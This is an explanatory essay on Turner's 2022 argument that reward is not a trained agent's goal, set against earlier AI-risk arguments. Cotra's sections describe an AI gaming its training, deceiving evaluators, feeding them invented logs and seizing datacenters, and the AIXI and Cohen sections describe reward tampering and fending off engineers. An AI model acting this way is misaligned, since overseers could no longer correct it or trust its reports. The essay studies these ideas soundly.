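# The 2022 argument that reward is not an AI agent's goal, and its part in later optimism about AI risk

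## Reinforcement learning, reward and the inner alignment problem

Reinforcement learning is a way of training software by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In July 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that systems trained this way do not generally come to want the reward. The distinction matters because a household machine that wants a high score has a reason to tamper with the panel where its owner enters the score, while one that wants a clean kitchen has no obvious reason to do so. Some of the people around Turner later built on his argument to claim that others had overstated the danger from advanced AI.

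### The training loop

Suppose a company is training a robot to put trash in a bin, a task Turner also used as an example. At each step the robot is in some *state* $s$, which consists of what its camera shows, where its arm is, and what it holds. It takes an *action* $a$, such as a motor command. The world moves to a new state, and the training setup issues a *reward* $r$, which might be 1 when a piece of trash lands in the bin and 0 at every other step. The reward can come from a program that monitors the bin or from a person pressing a button.

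The *return* $G$ adds up the rewards over time, usually with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, trash that lands after five steps adds about 0.59 to the return and trash that lands after ten adds about 0.35, so a quick robot outscores a slow one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, treats the discount as a design choice like the reward function, since both have to reflect the behaviour the designer wants.

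The robot's *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$. In the standard arrangement, the network receives the camera image but not the reward. The training algorithm receives the reward and uses it to change $\theta$.

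### Policy gradients, value tables and planners

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sorts reinforcement learning methods first by whether they learn a model of the environment. It then divides the model-free ones into methods that estimate values and methods that adjust the policy directly. Each of these families uses reward differently, and much of the dispute over Turner's essay depends on which family a person has in mind.

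**Policy gradient methods** adjust the policy directly. The simplest is REINFORCE, which the textbook chapter *REINFORCE* credits to Ronald Williams, who published it in 1992. It estimates the following quantity:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\, G_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the average return of a policy with parameters $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ is an average over episodes $\tau$ that the current policy generates, and $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. $G_k$ is the return counted from step $k$ onward. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$, points towards parameters that would make the action the robot took at step $k$ more probable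 in that state. The algorithm runs an episode, computes the sum in the brackets, multiplies it by a small learning rate and adds the result to $\theta$.

For example, suppose the robot comes to a crumpled can and must either grab it or roll past, and the network gives grabbing a probability of 0.2. The robot happens to grab the can, and the return is 1. If the network has one adjustable score per option and the learning rate is 0.5, a single update raises the probability of grabbing to about 0.36. If the return had been 0, the probability would have stayed at 0.2.

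Reward enters this calculation only as the multiplier $G_k$, which scales the change to the network. The formula does not require the network to represent reward, predict it or have it as a goal. But if a computation about reward helped to produce a rewarded action, the update can strengthen that computation along with everything else that contributed.

Deciding which actions contributed to the reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. REINFORCE solves it crudely, by crediting each action with all the reward that came after it and none that came before. A pointless swivel of the wheels just before a successful grab therefore becomes more likely too. The effect on such swivels tends to average out over many episodes, but slowly, because the estimates are noisy. To reduce the noise, practical versions subtract a baseline from $G_k$, commonly an estimate of the expected return from that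 state. An action then becomes more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used descendant, also limits how much one round of updates can change the policy.

**Value-based methods** learn how much return to expect from each state and derive the behaviour from those estimates. The cleanest example is value iteration, which keeps a table with one entry $V(s)$ per state and repeatedly recomputes every entry from its neighbours:

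$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \right]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. If dropping trash in the bin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the state with the gripper over the bin gets a value of 1. The state one step back gets 0.9, the one before it 0.81, and so on through the table. The policy then picks the action with the highest expected value.

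Value iteration provably converges to an optimal policy. Each sweep shrinks the largest error in the table by at least the factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ fifty sweeps reduce it to about half a percent of its original size. This result depends on strong assumptions. In Murphy's presentation, the states and actions are discrete, the discount is below 1, and the algorithm knows both the transition probabilities and the reward function. It also updates every state, including those the robot has never visited. When the algorithm has to learn from samples instead, a table-based method needs data on every pair of state and action, because experience with one pair doesn't generalize to others. If a neural network replaces the table, the estimates may diverge. Turner's essay disputes whether such guarantees are relevant to real agents.

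**Model-based planning** has the agent look ahead. It learns (or receives) a model that predicts the next state and the reward, then searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total:

$$\text{plan} = \arg\max_{a_0, \dots, a_d} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_d + \hat{V}(s_{d+1}) \,\big]$$

The agent looks for the sequence of actions, from now (step 0) to a horizon $d$ steps ahead, that has the largest expected sum of rewards plus $\hat{V}$, an estimate of the rewards after the horizon. In one common version, the agent carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

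Saying that the agent tries to get reward is close to a literal description of a planner's code. If the robot's model predicts that pressing the trainer's button also yields reward, the search will rank that plan on the same scale as tidying up. But the search ranks plans by *predicted* reward, and the prediction can be based on the wrong thing. A model that has only seen reward arrive when trash lands in the bin may have learned to predict it from the trash or from the button press, and the data are consistent with either.

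Some systems combine these families. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, trains a network to output a policy and a value estimate, and uses both to guide a search through possible moves.

### What the algorithm optimizes and what the policy pursues

Textbooks say that the agent's goal is to maximize expected return, and Murphy opens the same way. This description conflates the training algorithm with the policy it produces. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to increase $J(\theta)$, but what the policy itself pursues, if it pursues anything, is a separate question about the network's internals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. Its example is a bottle cap, which a designer has optimized to keep water in the bottle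 but which does not itself search for ways to do so.

After training, the company can disconnect the trash robot's reward button, and if the robot's policy is fixed, it will go on carrying trash to the bin. Its network might contain only reflexes, such as reaching for whatever looks like a can. It might instead contain a planning process aimed at getting trash into the bin, or one aimed at button presses, which tidies because tidying has always led to presses. As long as the robot can't reach the button, all three could earn the same return, so the trainers can't tell from the return alone which one they have built.

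Two terms from Hubinger and colleagues divide the resulting problem:

- *Outer alignment* is the task of choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want. A company that wants a tidy house but pays its robot one point per item in the bin has failed at this, since the objective attaches no cost to a smashed vase or to a passport in the trash.
- *Inner alignment* is the task of getting a trained system that pursues the training objective. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door it meets in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and assorted red objects, it may head for the door, or it may head just as competently for the red objects.

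Strictly, the second definition applies only to trained systems that search for ways to achieve some objective. It doesn't cover systems that have only learned reflexes, because they have no objective to align.

In reinforcement learning the training objective is generally expected return, so a system that wanted reward for its own sake would, awkwardly, count as inner aligned if the term is read literally. Turner mentions this in passing in his essay. Whether the label fits depends largely on whether "the objective" means the rule as its author wrote it (reach a door) or the number that the machine computes, which are the same until the agent can interfere with the computation.

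### Getting the reward without doing the task

*Specification gaming* means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, while the scoring system works as built. Murphy's example is a soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball, which is meant to help it learn. The agent might learn to keep touching the ball and backing off instead of trying to win.

*Reward tampering* means changing the mechanism that computes or stores the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, exclude gaming from the term. In one of their examples, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable enough agent could use the bug to give itself a high score. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also lists influencing the people whose feedback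 trains the reward function and manipulating the function's inputs, neither of which has to involve code. The trash robot, for example, might manipulate its inputs by taping a photograph of a full bin over the sensor.

An agent is *wireheading* when it takes control of its own reward signal and keeps it high. In the classic example, from experiments in the 1950s, rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode, and they pressed it so much that they forgot food and sleep. *Causal Machine Learning* uses the word only for an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function. "Reward hacking" is used more loosely. Murphy applies it to agents that exploit a badly specified reward, and other writers extend it to agents that want the reward itself.

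Everitt and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning agents will often have an instrumental goal to tamper. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. The conclusion follows almost immediately for an agent that optimizes reward and can increase it by tampering. But they define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimizes a reward signal, and they limit their analysis to outer alignment. They therefore leave open whether training a neural network with REINFORCE or PPO produces such an agent.

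### How reinforcement learning applies to language models

Training a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, begins with *pretraining*, in which the network learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each next fragment of a word from what came before. This stage involves no reward. Developers then treat the network as a policy and continue with reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, the prompt $x$ is the state, the whole answer $y$ is the action, and there is a single reward $R(x,y)$ at the end. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from a second model trained to predict human preferences. In longer tasks, the model calls tools and sees the results, and the reward may come only after many turns. Murphy lists mostly policy gradient methods for this stage, including PPO. One exception is AlphaProof, which writes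 formal mathematical proofs and starts from a pretrained language model but is then trained by AlphaZero's method.

Developers often add a penalty for straying from the model as it stood before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ideal policy gives the right answer about 45% of the time. An answer to which the reference model assigns no probability at all keeps none, however high its reward. Training of this sort reweights what the network could already produce, and a network that has read much of the internet can already produce a great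 deal, including text about reinforcement learning and about how companies train language models. It may well have a concept of reward before it receives any. The trash robot, starting from random parameters, has no such concept, and Turner's essay acknowledged that pretraining changes the starting point in a way he had not yet tried to analyse.

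## Before July 2022: reward maximizers in arguments about AI risk

Turner argued against the belief that a capable enough system trained by reinforcement learning will treat reward as its goal. He had held this belief himself through his doctorate, and his theorems about power-seeking concern policies that are optimal for a reward function. Versions of the belief appear in two decades of writing on AI, but they differ widely in strength. Some writers defined the agent as a reward maximizer, which makes the belief true by definition but leaves open whether anyone will ever build such an agent. Others tried to show that ordinary training would produce one.

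### Agents that maximize reward by definition

The purest case is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out at length in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is a mathematical definition, and no computer could carry out the calculation in full. At each step $k$ the agent picks an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. It picks the action by this rule:

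$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[\, r_k + \dots + r_m \,\big] \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum runs over every computer program $q$ that would turn the agent's actions, up to the final step $m$, into exactly that sequence of observations and rewards. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world works. Its length in bits is $\ell(q)$, and each extra bit halves its weight. Programs that contradict what the agent has already seen are excluded. The alternating sums and maxima work back from step $m$ to the present, averaging over what the world might do and choosing the best action each time. The quantity in the square brackets is total future reward. AIXI is therefore a model-based planner with unlimited search and every computable model of the world, and its goal is reward because Hutter chose reward as the quantity to maximize.

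Suppose AIXI controls the trash robot. For a month, it has received a reward of 1 whenever trash landed in the bin, and each time the number 1 also appeared in a memory cell. Some of the programs that fit this record compute reward from the trash, and others compute it from the cell. If the cell programs are right, overwriting the cell earns the maximum reward at every step, which is more than tidying can earn. Once AIXI can reach the cell and has enough evidence that the cell determines its reward, it will overwrite it. It will also have a reason to keep engineers away, since anyone who repaired the cell would lower its total reward. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, nobody can make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking", a result that goes back to Ring and Orseau in 2011.

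In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the worry to machines that people might actually build. He describes learning algorithms that gradually construct an evaluation function, which assigns values to states, state-action pairs, or policies. His example is a program that learns backgammon by improving its estimates of how good each board position is. He argues that such a program keeps the same final values as it learns and only gets better at estimating what is useful for achieving them. Insofar as a reinforcement learner has a final goal at all, he writes, "that goal remains constant: to maximize future reward". He concludes that wireheading is a likely outcome in any reinforcement learner whose world model is good enough for it to discover the option.

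So Bostrom had in mind value-based methods with a world model added, and the passage doesn't describe REINFORCE or its descendants. Even for value-based methods the argument has a gap. A backgammon network maps board positions to expected wins, and it has no estimate for "I control the scorekeeper" because no such position ever comes up. Bostrom's condition about the world model is meant to fill this gap, but it does so only if the agent represents its own reward channel and ranks its plans by what will come through that channel. A planner that searches over predicted reward may well do both. Whether other trained systems would is an empirical question. Bostrom hedges his premise with "insofar as" but drops the hedge by the time he writes about "any reinforcement agent".

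Mainstream researchers used much the same language without expressing alarm. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, all at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of their examples is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to find pebble beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation. They also wrote that the "singular goal" of a kitchen robot is to maximize a reward signal that measures cleanliness.

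Silver and colleagues' hypothesis concerns behaviour, although it sounds like the view Turner attacked. They define a good agent as one that performs well at maximizing cumulative reward, and they say that they do not address the nature of the agent. A squirrel with a hundred separate urges that jointly keep it fed would meet this definition as well as one that calculates its future satiety. They also treat reward as something the agent observes, whereas in the standard policy gradient setup only the training algorithm receives it. Safety researchers often started from the idea of maximizing reward too. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, write that reinforcement learning agents "are designed to maximize reward".

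### Cotra's argument from training

Ajeya Cotra tried to show how training could lead a model to seek reward. Her argument appeared in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, published on 18 July 2022, the same month as Turner's essay. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do the computer work of a research scientist. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Magma then applies reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with rewards based on human judgment and automatic scores.

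Cotra makes three assumptions. The first is that AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can. The second is that this training method, scaled up, is enough to produce models that can automate scientific research. The third is that the companies make only a naive safety effort, testing and correcting Alex's behaviour until it looks acceptable in everyday situations. She adopts the first and third to see what would happen without further precautions, and does not claim that they are true. If all three hold, she thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not.

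Magma wants Alex to do machine learning research and to work closely with people, so Cotra argues that Alex would come to understand that it is a model in training, how its rewards arise and where its evaluators make mistakes. Cotra calls this *situational awareness*. Some of those mistakes would lead the evaluators to reward dishonesty. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably have received more reward for keeping quiet. The highest-scoring strategy is therefore to look as good as possible to the evaluators, even where this conflicts with their intentions. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

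She considers the obvious remedies, such as more careful evaluators, artificial situations that tempt Alex to misbehave, and penalties for whatever Magma catches. In her view, these change how Alex would game its training but don't remove the incentive to do so. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, for example, Alex has an incentive to manipulate them too. Straightforward honesty could at best earn as much reward as gaming the training, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would earn more.

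Much of Cotra's argument depends on the step from "this strategy would score higher" to "Alex will adopt it". Some people had suggested to her that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy for training to find, so that it would persist even if it got somewhat less reward. She replies that it would be "dangerous and brittle" to bet on a training process powerful enough to produce a transformative model and yet weak enough to leave it honest when honesty predictably gets less reward. Her reply gives a reason to doubt that training would conveniently miss the higher-scoring strategy, but it doesn't explain how the updates would build that strategy. A policy gradient method can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, though it's hard to believe that a model that has learned from so much human behaviour would never try flattery or concealment.

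In the second half of the story Magma deploys huge numbers of copies of Alex, which speed up research until people can no longer follow it. The rewards now depend on crude signs, such as whether profits are going up. If Alex still pursues reward, seizing control of the rewards eventually beats earning them. Cotra works through what "reward" might mean to it:

- If Alex cares about the number in Magma's records, it can capture the datacenter and edit the number.
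- If it cares about certain people entering a high number, it can take them hostage.
- If it cares about people believing that it does well, it can show them invented logs, or tamper with their beliefs more directly.

But Cotra's conclusion doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward. She finds it "very plausible" that Alex would instead have a mixture of drives only loosely connected with reward, much as people, whom evolution selected for genetic fitness, came to want companionship, money and prestige. Alex would still satisfy these drives better outside human control. It could also have behaved exactly like a reward maximizer during training, since any other behaviour would have earned it less reward and risked having its drives changed. This second argument is a case for scheming. Unlike the first, it assumes that Alex's drives are ambitious enough to make taking control worthwhile and that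 Alex hides them consistently. Showing that trained models don't want reward would rebut only the first argument.

### An agent that has to work out what its reward means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published the most explicit version of the older argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* in August 2022, too late for Turner's essay to have been a reply to it. They analyse an idealized agent that is uncertain about its goal and learns about it from reward. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number on the box, or that its reward is whatever number the camera sees. Ordinary experience supports both hypotheses equally, because the two numbers differ only if someone does something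 like holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens.

The authors derive the danger from six assumptions, which amount to the following:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis and in favour of the box hypothesis.
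4. An experiment to tell the two apart would cost it little.
5. With a rich enough range of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including control over its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Some invented numbers illustrate the middle assumptions. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 a step by improving the world. Holding up the paper earns 1 a step if the camera hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. Trying the paper once risks 0.5 and might gain 500. The trial is worthwhile unless the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability below about one in a thousand, which in AIXI's terms means that the hypothesis takes about ten more bits to write down. The trial would succeed because the camera does deliver the reward. From then on the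 agent does best by securing the camera against interference, and the last two assumptions imply that people could not stop it. In an article for The Decoder, an AI news site, the authors wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

None of the six assumptions specifies a training algorithm, but the first two exclude many of the systems that policy gradient training has produced. They describe an agent that tries to work out where its reward comes from and plans experiments to find out. A network trained with PPO doesn't have to do either. The third and fourth assumptions barely apply to a system that doesn't consider the two hypotheses. The last two are about what a powerful agent could accomplish, and would apply whatever its goal was. So the argument covers a PPO-trained network only if training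 has produced such a planner inside it.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), an essay written for a prize competition, Michael Cohen answered critics who had objected that advanced agents would not try to maximize reward. He granted that a chess program can collect reward very well while trying only to win at chess. But he considered a system that is repeatedly put into unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. It can succeed only by treating reward as evidence of what counts as success, testing ideas about where reward comes from, and acting on the best of them. Cohen saw no difference between doing this and deliberately optimizing reward, and he argued that an agent must be able to do it to perform well across a wide enough range of environments. He conceded that earlier writers had been wrong to suppose that a reinforcement learner would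 consider only the equivalent of the camera hypothesis, but his own argument requires only that the agent take that hypothesis seriously.

The video game case does establish that, if the policy can see the score, training on many new games will favour policies that can read a score and work out how to raise it. Cohen's argument also requires such a policy to apply the same strategy to tasks it already knows how to do, and to prefer the signal when raising it and doing the task require different actions. He says the agent would at least consider the strategy on other tasks and would discover that it works there too. This is a prediction about how a learned skill generalizes, and the fifty attempts don't test it.

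### What Yudkowsky's list claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published on 5 June, is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In the sixteenth item, Yudkowsky writes that training hard on an exact loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) "doesn't thereby create an explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI goes on to pursue in new circumstances. This is nearly the opposite of assuming that trained agents maximize reward, though Turner has read *AGI Ruin* as another case of that assumption. Yudkowsky supports his claim with the evolutionary analogy that Cotra also uses: natural selection optimized people for passing on their genes, and people do not explicitly pursue that. In the next item, he adds that nobody has a general method for putting a particular inner property into a system or checking that it is there.

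Items 18 to 20 do discuss agents that optimize reward, and they are probably where Turner's reading comes from. According to item 18, a reward signal is not reliable evidence that an action was good, because an agent can also produce the signal by deceiving or replacing the people who send it. An AI that strongly optimized the signal would therefore kill its operators, "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal". With "even if", Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument a success that he has just said he doesn't expect. Item 20 makes the same kind of conditional argument, that because human raters make systematic errors, an AI that perfectly learned and maximized what earns their approval would also be fatal.

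Item 19 is the hardest to read this way. Yudkowsky writes that current methods, insofar as they work at all, can only align a system with direct functions of its sense data and rewards. His example is an AI that kills everyone to keep control of its reward button. Taken alone, this sounds like a prediction that training yields reward maximizers when it goes to plan, but in the same item he allows that a system's goal might end up pointing to something in the outside world "by accident", and refers to "whatever goal accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over". On the whole, *AGI Ruin* presents a dilemma: training probably will not give an AI the goal of maximizing reward, and it would be fatal if it did.

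### Who assumed it and who argued for it

Hutter assumed reward maximization by definition, and Bostrom largely did the same, taking the assumption from the textbook description of the learning problem. Silver and his co-authors defined the problem in the same way but made no claim about what a successful agent wants. Cotra argued that reward-seeking was one of two likely results of training. Cohen both assumed reward maximization and argued for it. His paper with Hutter and Osborne stipulates a planner that learns its goal from reward, and his later essay argues that capable trained agents would have to behave like that planner. Yudkowsky neither assumed reward maximization nor argued for it.

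Turner's claim about what training produces therefore bears most directly on Bostrom's general conclusion, the first branch of Cotra's argument and Cohen's essay. It agrees with Yudkowsky's sixteenth item and doesn't contradict the result about AIXI, which Turner accepted while denying that trained networks are on their way to becoming anything like AIXI.

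## July 2022: the argument that reward is not the optimization target

Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* on 25 July 2022, a week after Cotra's essay about the fictional company Magma. He credits many conversations with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, who had challenged his unstated assumptions, and says he isn't sure who came up with the idea. The post argues against the belief that trained agents pursue reward, which Turner found in the standard reinforcement learning textbook and in well-known surveys of the field.

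Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it can't have both. A trash robot of this kind that had to choose between pressing its trainer's reward button and cleaning the floor would press the button. The definition concerns what the agent chooses, so a robot could meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

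### Three claims under one title

Turner lists two senses in which reward is not the optimization target. One combines a point about definitions with a forecast, so he makes three claims in all, and they need quite different amounts of evidence.

The *definitional claim* is that reward doesn't become an agent's goal merely because the agent learned by reinforcement. Turner opens with a textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The definition describes the training algorithm, not the policy it produces. Olli Järviniemi, in a review posted as a comment on the essay, thought it was most clearly right on this point. He wrote that some people treat reward maximization as true by definition when it is "a highly non-trivial claim that needs to be argued for", and that he used to do so himself.

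Turner's retrospective on the essay gives another example, from an alignment workshop where Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented a slide about agents maximizing reward and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A commenter suggested that Bengio had been talking about the training setup and Turner about the policy. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant trained policies, but added that Bengio later seemed to back down.

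Turner's *reinforcement claim* is that a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement, a rule for when and how strongly to change the network. According to Turner, most practitioners instead treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is, so that a reward of 1 records how good it is to have the trash in the bin. Suppose the company adds 1 to every reward in a one-step task. Under the practitioners' view nothing has changed, because every outcome is still better or worse than the others by the same amount. But a robot that idles now receives 1 instead of 0, and REINFORCE without a baseline makes idling more likely after that attempt. Over many attempts the extra terms in the updates cancel on average, which may be why the two views are easy to confuse.

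Turner notes that practitioners already think as he does about reward shaping, where they add rewards to help an agent learn, such as a bonus for touching the ball in soccer. Presumably nobody who adds that bonus thinks touching the ball is valuable in itself.

The *prediction* is that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". Turner states this without qualification in his summary but includes "probably" in the heading above the argument. Someone can accept the other two claims and reject this one, since an update rule that doesn't mention goals could still produce a network whose goal is reward. Most of the later dispute is about the prediction, which the essay's arguments support less well than they do the other two claims.

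### What a bite of pizza reinforces

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in the brain. Credit assignment then makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that the evening would be fun, the knowledge that the pizza shop was nearby, the routine for taking out a wallet and the habit of raising a slice to the mouth. None of these is about reward. The person becomes slightly more inclined to see friends, go to that shop and eat what is on the plate.

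Suppose the same person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding". Credit assignment would strengthen that thought as well, and after enough meals the person would increasingly act for the sake of reward. Turner calls this a path to reward optimization and wireheading. He adds in a footnote that this person was also thinking about the street and the shop, so the update would strengthen some ordinary thoughts too.

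The example supports the definitional and reinforcement claims well, because the same bite and the same reward affect two people differently. For the same reason, it can't establish the prediction, which depends on what trained systems are "thinking" when the reward arrives. Turner therefore needs a reason to expect that thoughts about reward will be rare early in training. He imagines an objector asking why a young agent wouldn't think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it". He replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally think that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, and asks why anyone would consider either scenario.

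The comparison is imperfect because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does, whereas the reward changes with its actions. A concept of reward would therefore be more useful than a concept of blue walls to a network that learns to predict consequences. The comparison works best for a robot that starts from random parameters and never observes its reward. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about reward before it receives any, and Turner conceded in 2025 that he had not understood what this would allow.

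Turner also replaces the word "reward", whose everyday meaning suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". A person presses the cognition-updater button whenever the robot puts trash in the can. Eventually the robot learns that the button changes its cognition, and it considers pressing the button itself, which would make it press the button more often in future. Turner asks why it would want that. Past updates strengthened its computations about trash and never reinforced thoughts about getting updates, so he concludes that it won't press the button to get one.

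Replacing "reward" with "cognition-updates" is a good test of the definitional claim. "An agent that learns from cognition-updates will want cognition-updates" does not sound true by definition, or even especially likely. But renaming reward doesn't show what a network has learned, and the conclusion about the button depends on Turner's premise that the updates strengthened computations about trash. He defends this premise in a footnote. He thinks networks learn most easily by building on abstractions they already have. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general. If that's right, a network that already has an abstraction for "what the evaluators will reward" should easily build on that one too.

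### Convergence theorems and the untried button

Value iteration and related methods provably converge to a policy that is optimal for the reward function, but Turner argues that this doesn't settle the matter, because the same reasoning would predict that people become drug addicts. Suppose that taking cocaine would be extremely rewarding and that the nearest supply is on the other side of the world. After enough sweeps of value iteration, the drug's high value would propagate back to your living room, and the policy would have you travel across the world to take it.

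Real learners don't do this, because they don't update on every state. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner expects real agents to explore selectively and not try wireheading. He concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply "even a little—even in spirit".

A small calculation shows how much depends on exploration. Suppose the trash robot has three options in a single situation. Picking up trash earns 1, idling earns 0, and pressing the reward button earns 10. The policy has one adjustable score, or logit, per action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. When the robot takes action $a$ and receives reward $r$, REINFORCE with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline changes the score $z_i$ of each action $i$ by

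$$\Delta z_i = r\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i = a] - \pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the current probability of action $i$ and $\mathbf{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for the action the robot took and 0 for the others. Averaged over everything the robot might do, the change is $\pi_i (r_i - \bar r)$. Here $r_i$ is the reward for action $i$, and $\bar r$ is the expected reward, which starts at 0.509.

| Action | Reward | Starting probability | After one trash pickup | After one button press | Expected gradient at the start |
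|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash | 1 | 0.499 | 0.730 | 0.0002 | +0.2450 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.0002 | −0.2545 |
| Button | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.9997 | +0.0095 |

After one rewarded pickup, the robot picks up trash 73% of the time and has become slightly less likely to press the button. The expected gradient for the button is still positive, but almost all of it comes from the one attempt in a thousand in which the robot presses the button and gets a reward of 10. On every other attempt, the button's score stays the same or falls a little. If the robot does press the button, a single update makes it do so almost every time from then on.

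The outcome depends on whether the robot ever tries the button. If its policy stayed at the starting probabilities, the chance of at least one press in a thousand attempts would be about 63%. But each pickup makes other actions less likely, so if the robot learns as it goes, the chance is only about 8%. With unlimited attempts it would press the button eventually, because softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. The theorems are right about that limit, but Turner argues that real training stops far short of it.

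Turner also considers a robot that happens to press the button early in training, while exploring. Credit assignment will make the robot more likely to press it again, so he suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can model what pressing it would do. This is sensible advice, but the prediction then depends on someone taking this precaution, and on the designers knowing where all such buttons are.

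A table of three actions leaves out most of what matters in a neural network. In the table, each action has its own score, and reinforcing trash pickup changes the chance of pressing the button only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. In a network, actions share parameters, so an update after one action can change behaviour in situations that never came up in training. If training builds up a tendency to tidy rooms, the robot may ignore a button it has never touched, but if it builds up a tendency to do whatever earns a high score, the robot may press the button once it learns what the button does. Both robots could have the same table, because it records how often a robot picks up trash but not why.

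The argument from exploration therefore refutes a supposed proof that trained agents must maximize reward, which supports the definitional claim. It supports the prediction less, because a cautious agent avoids actions that it expects to kill it, and pressing a reward button may not seem dangerous. An agent with a good model of the world can also work out what the button does without having tried it.

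### What selection for reward also selects

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner accepts that training selects for high reward but rejects the inference that it therefore produces agents that want reward. Like Cotra and Yudkowsky, he points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their goal. Selecting for X therefore does not always produce something that optimizes X. The example supports the definitional claim, but Turner says it shows only that the selection argument is too weak to settle the matter alone.

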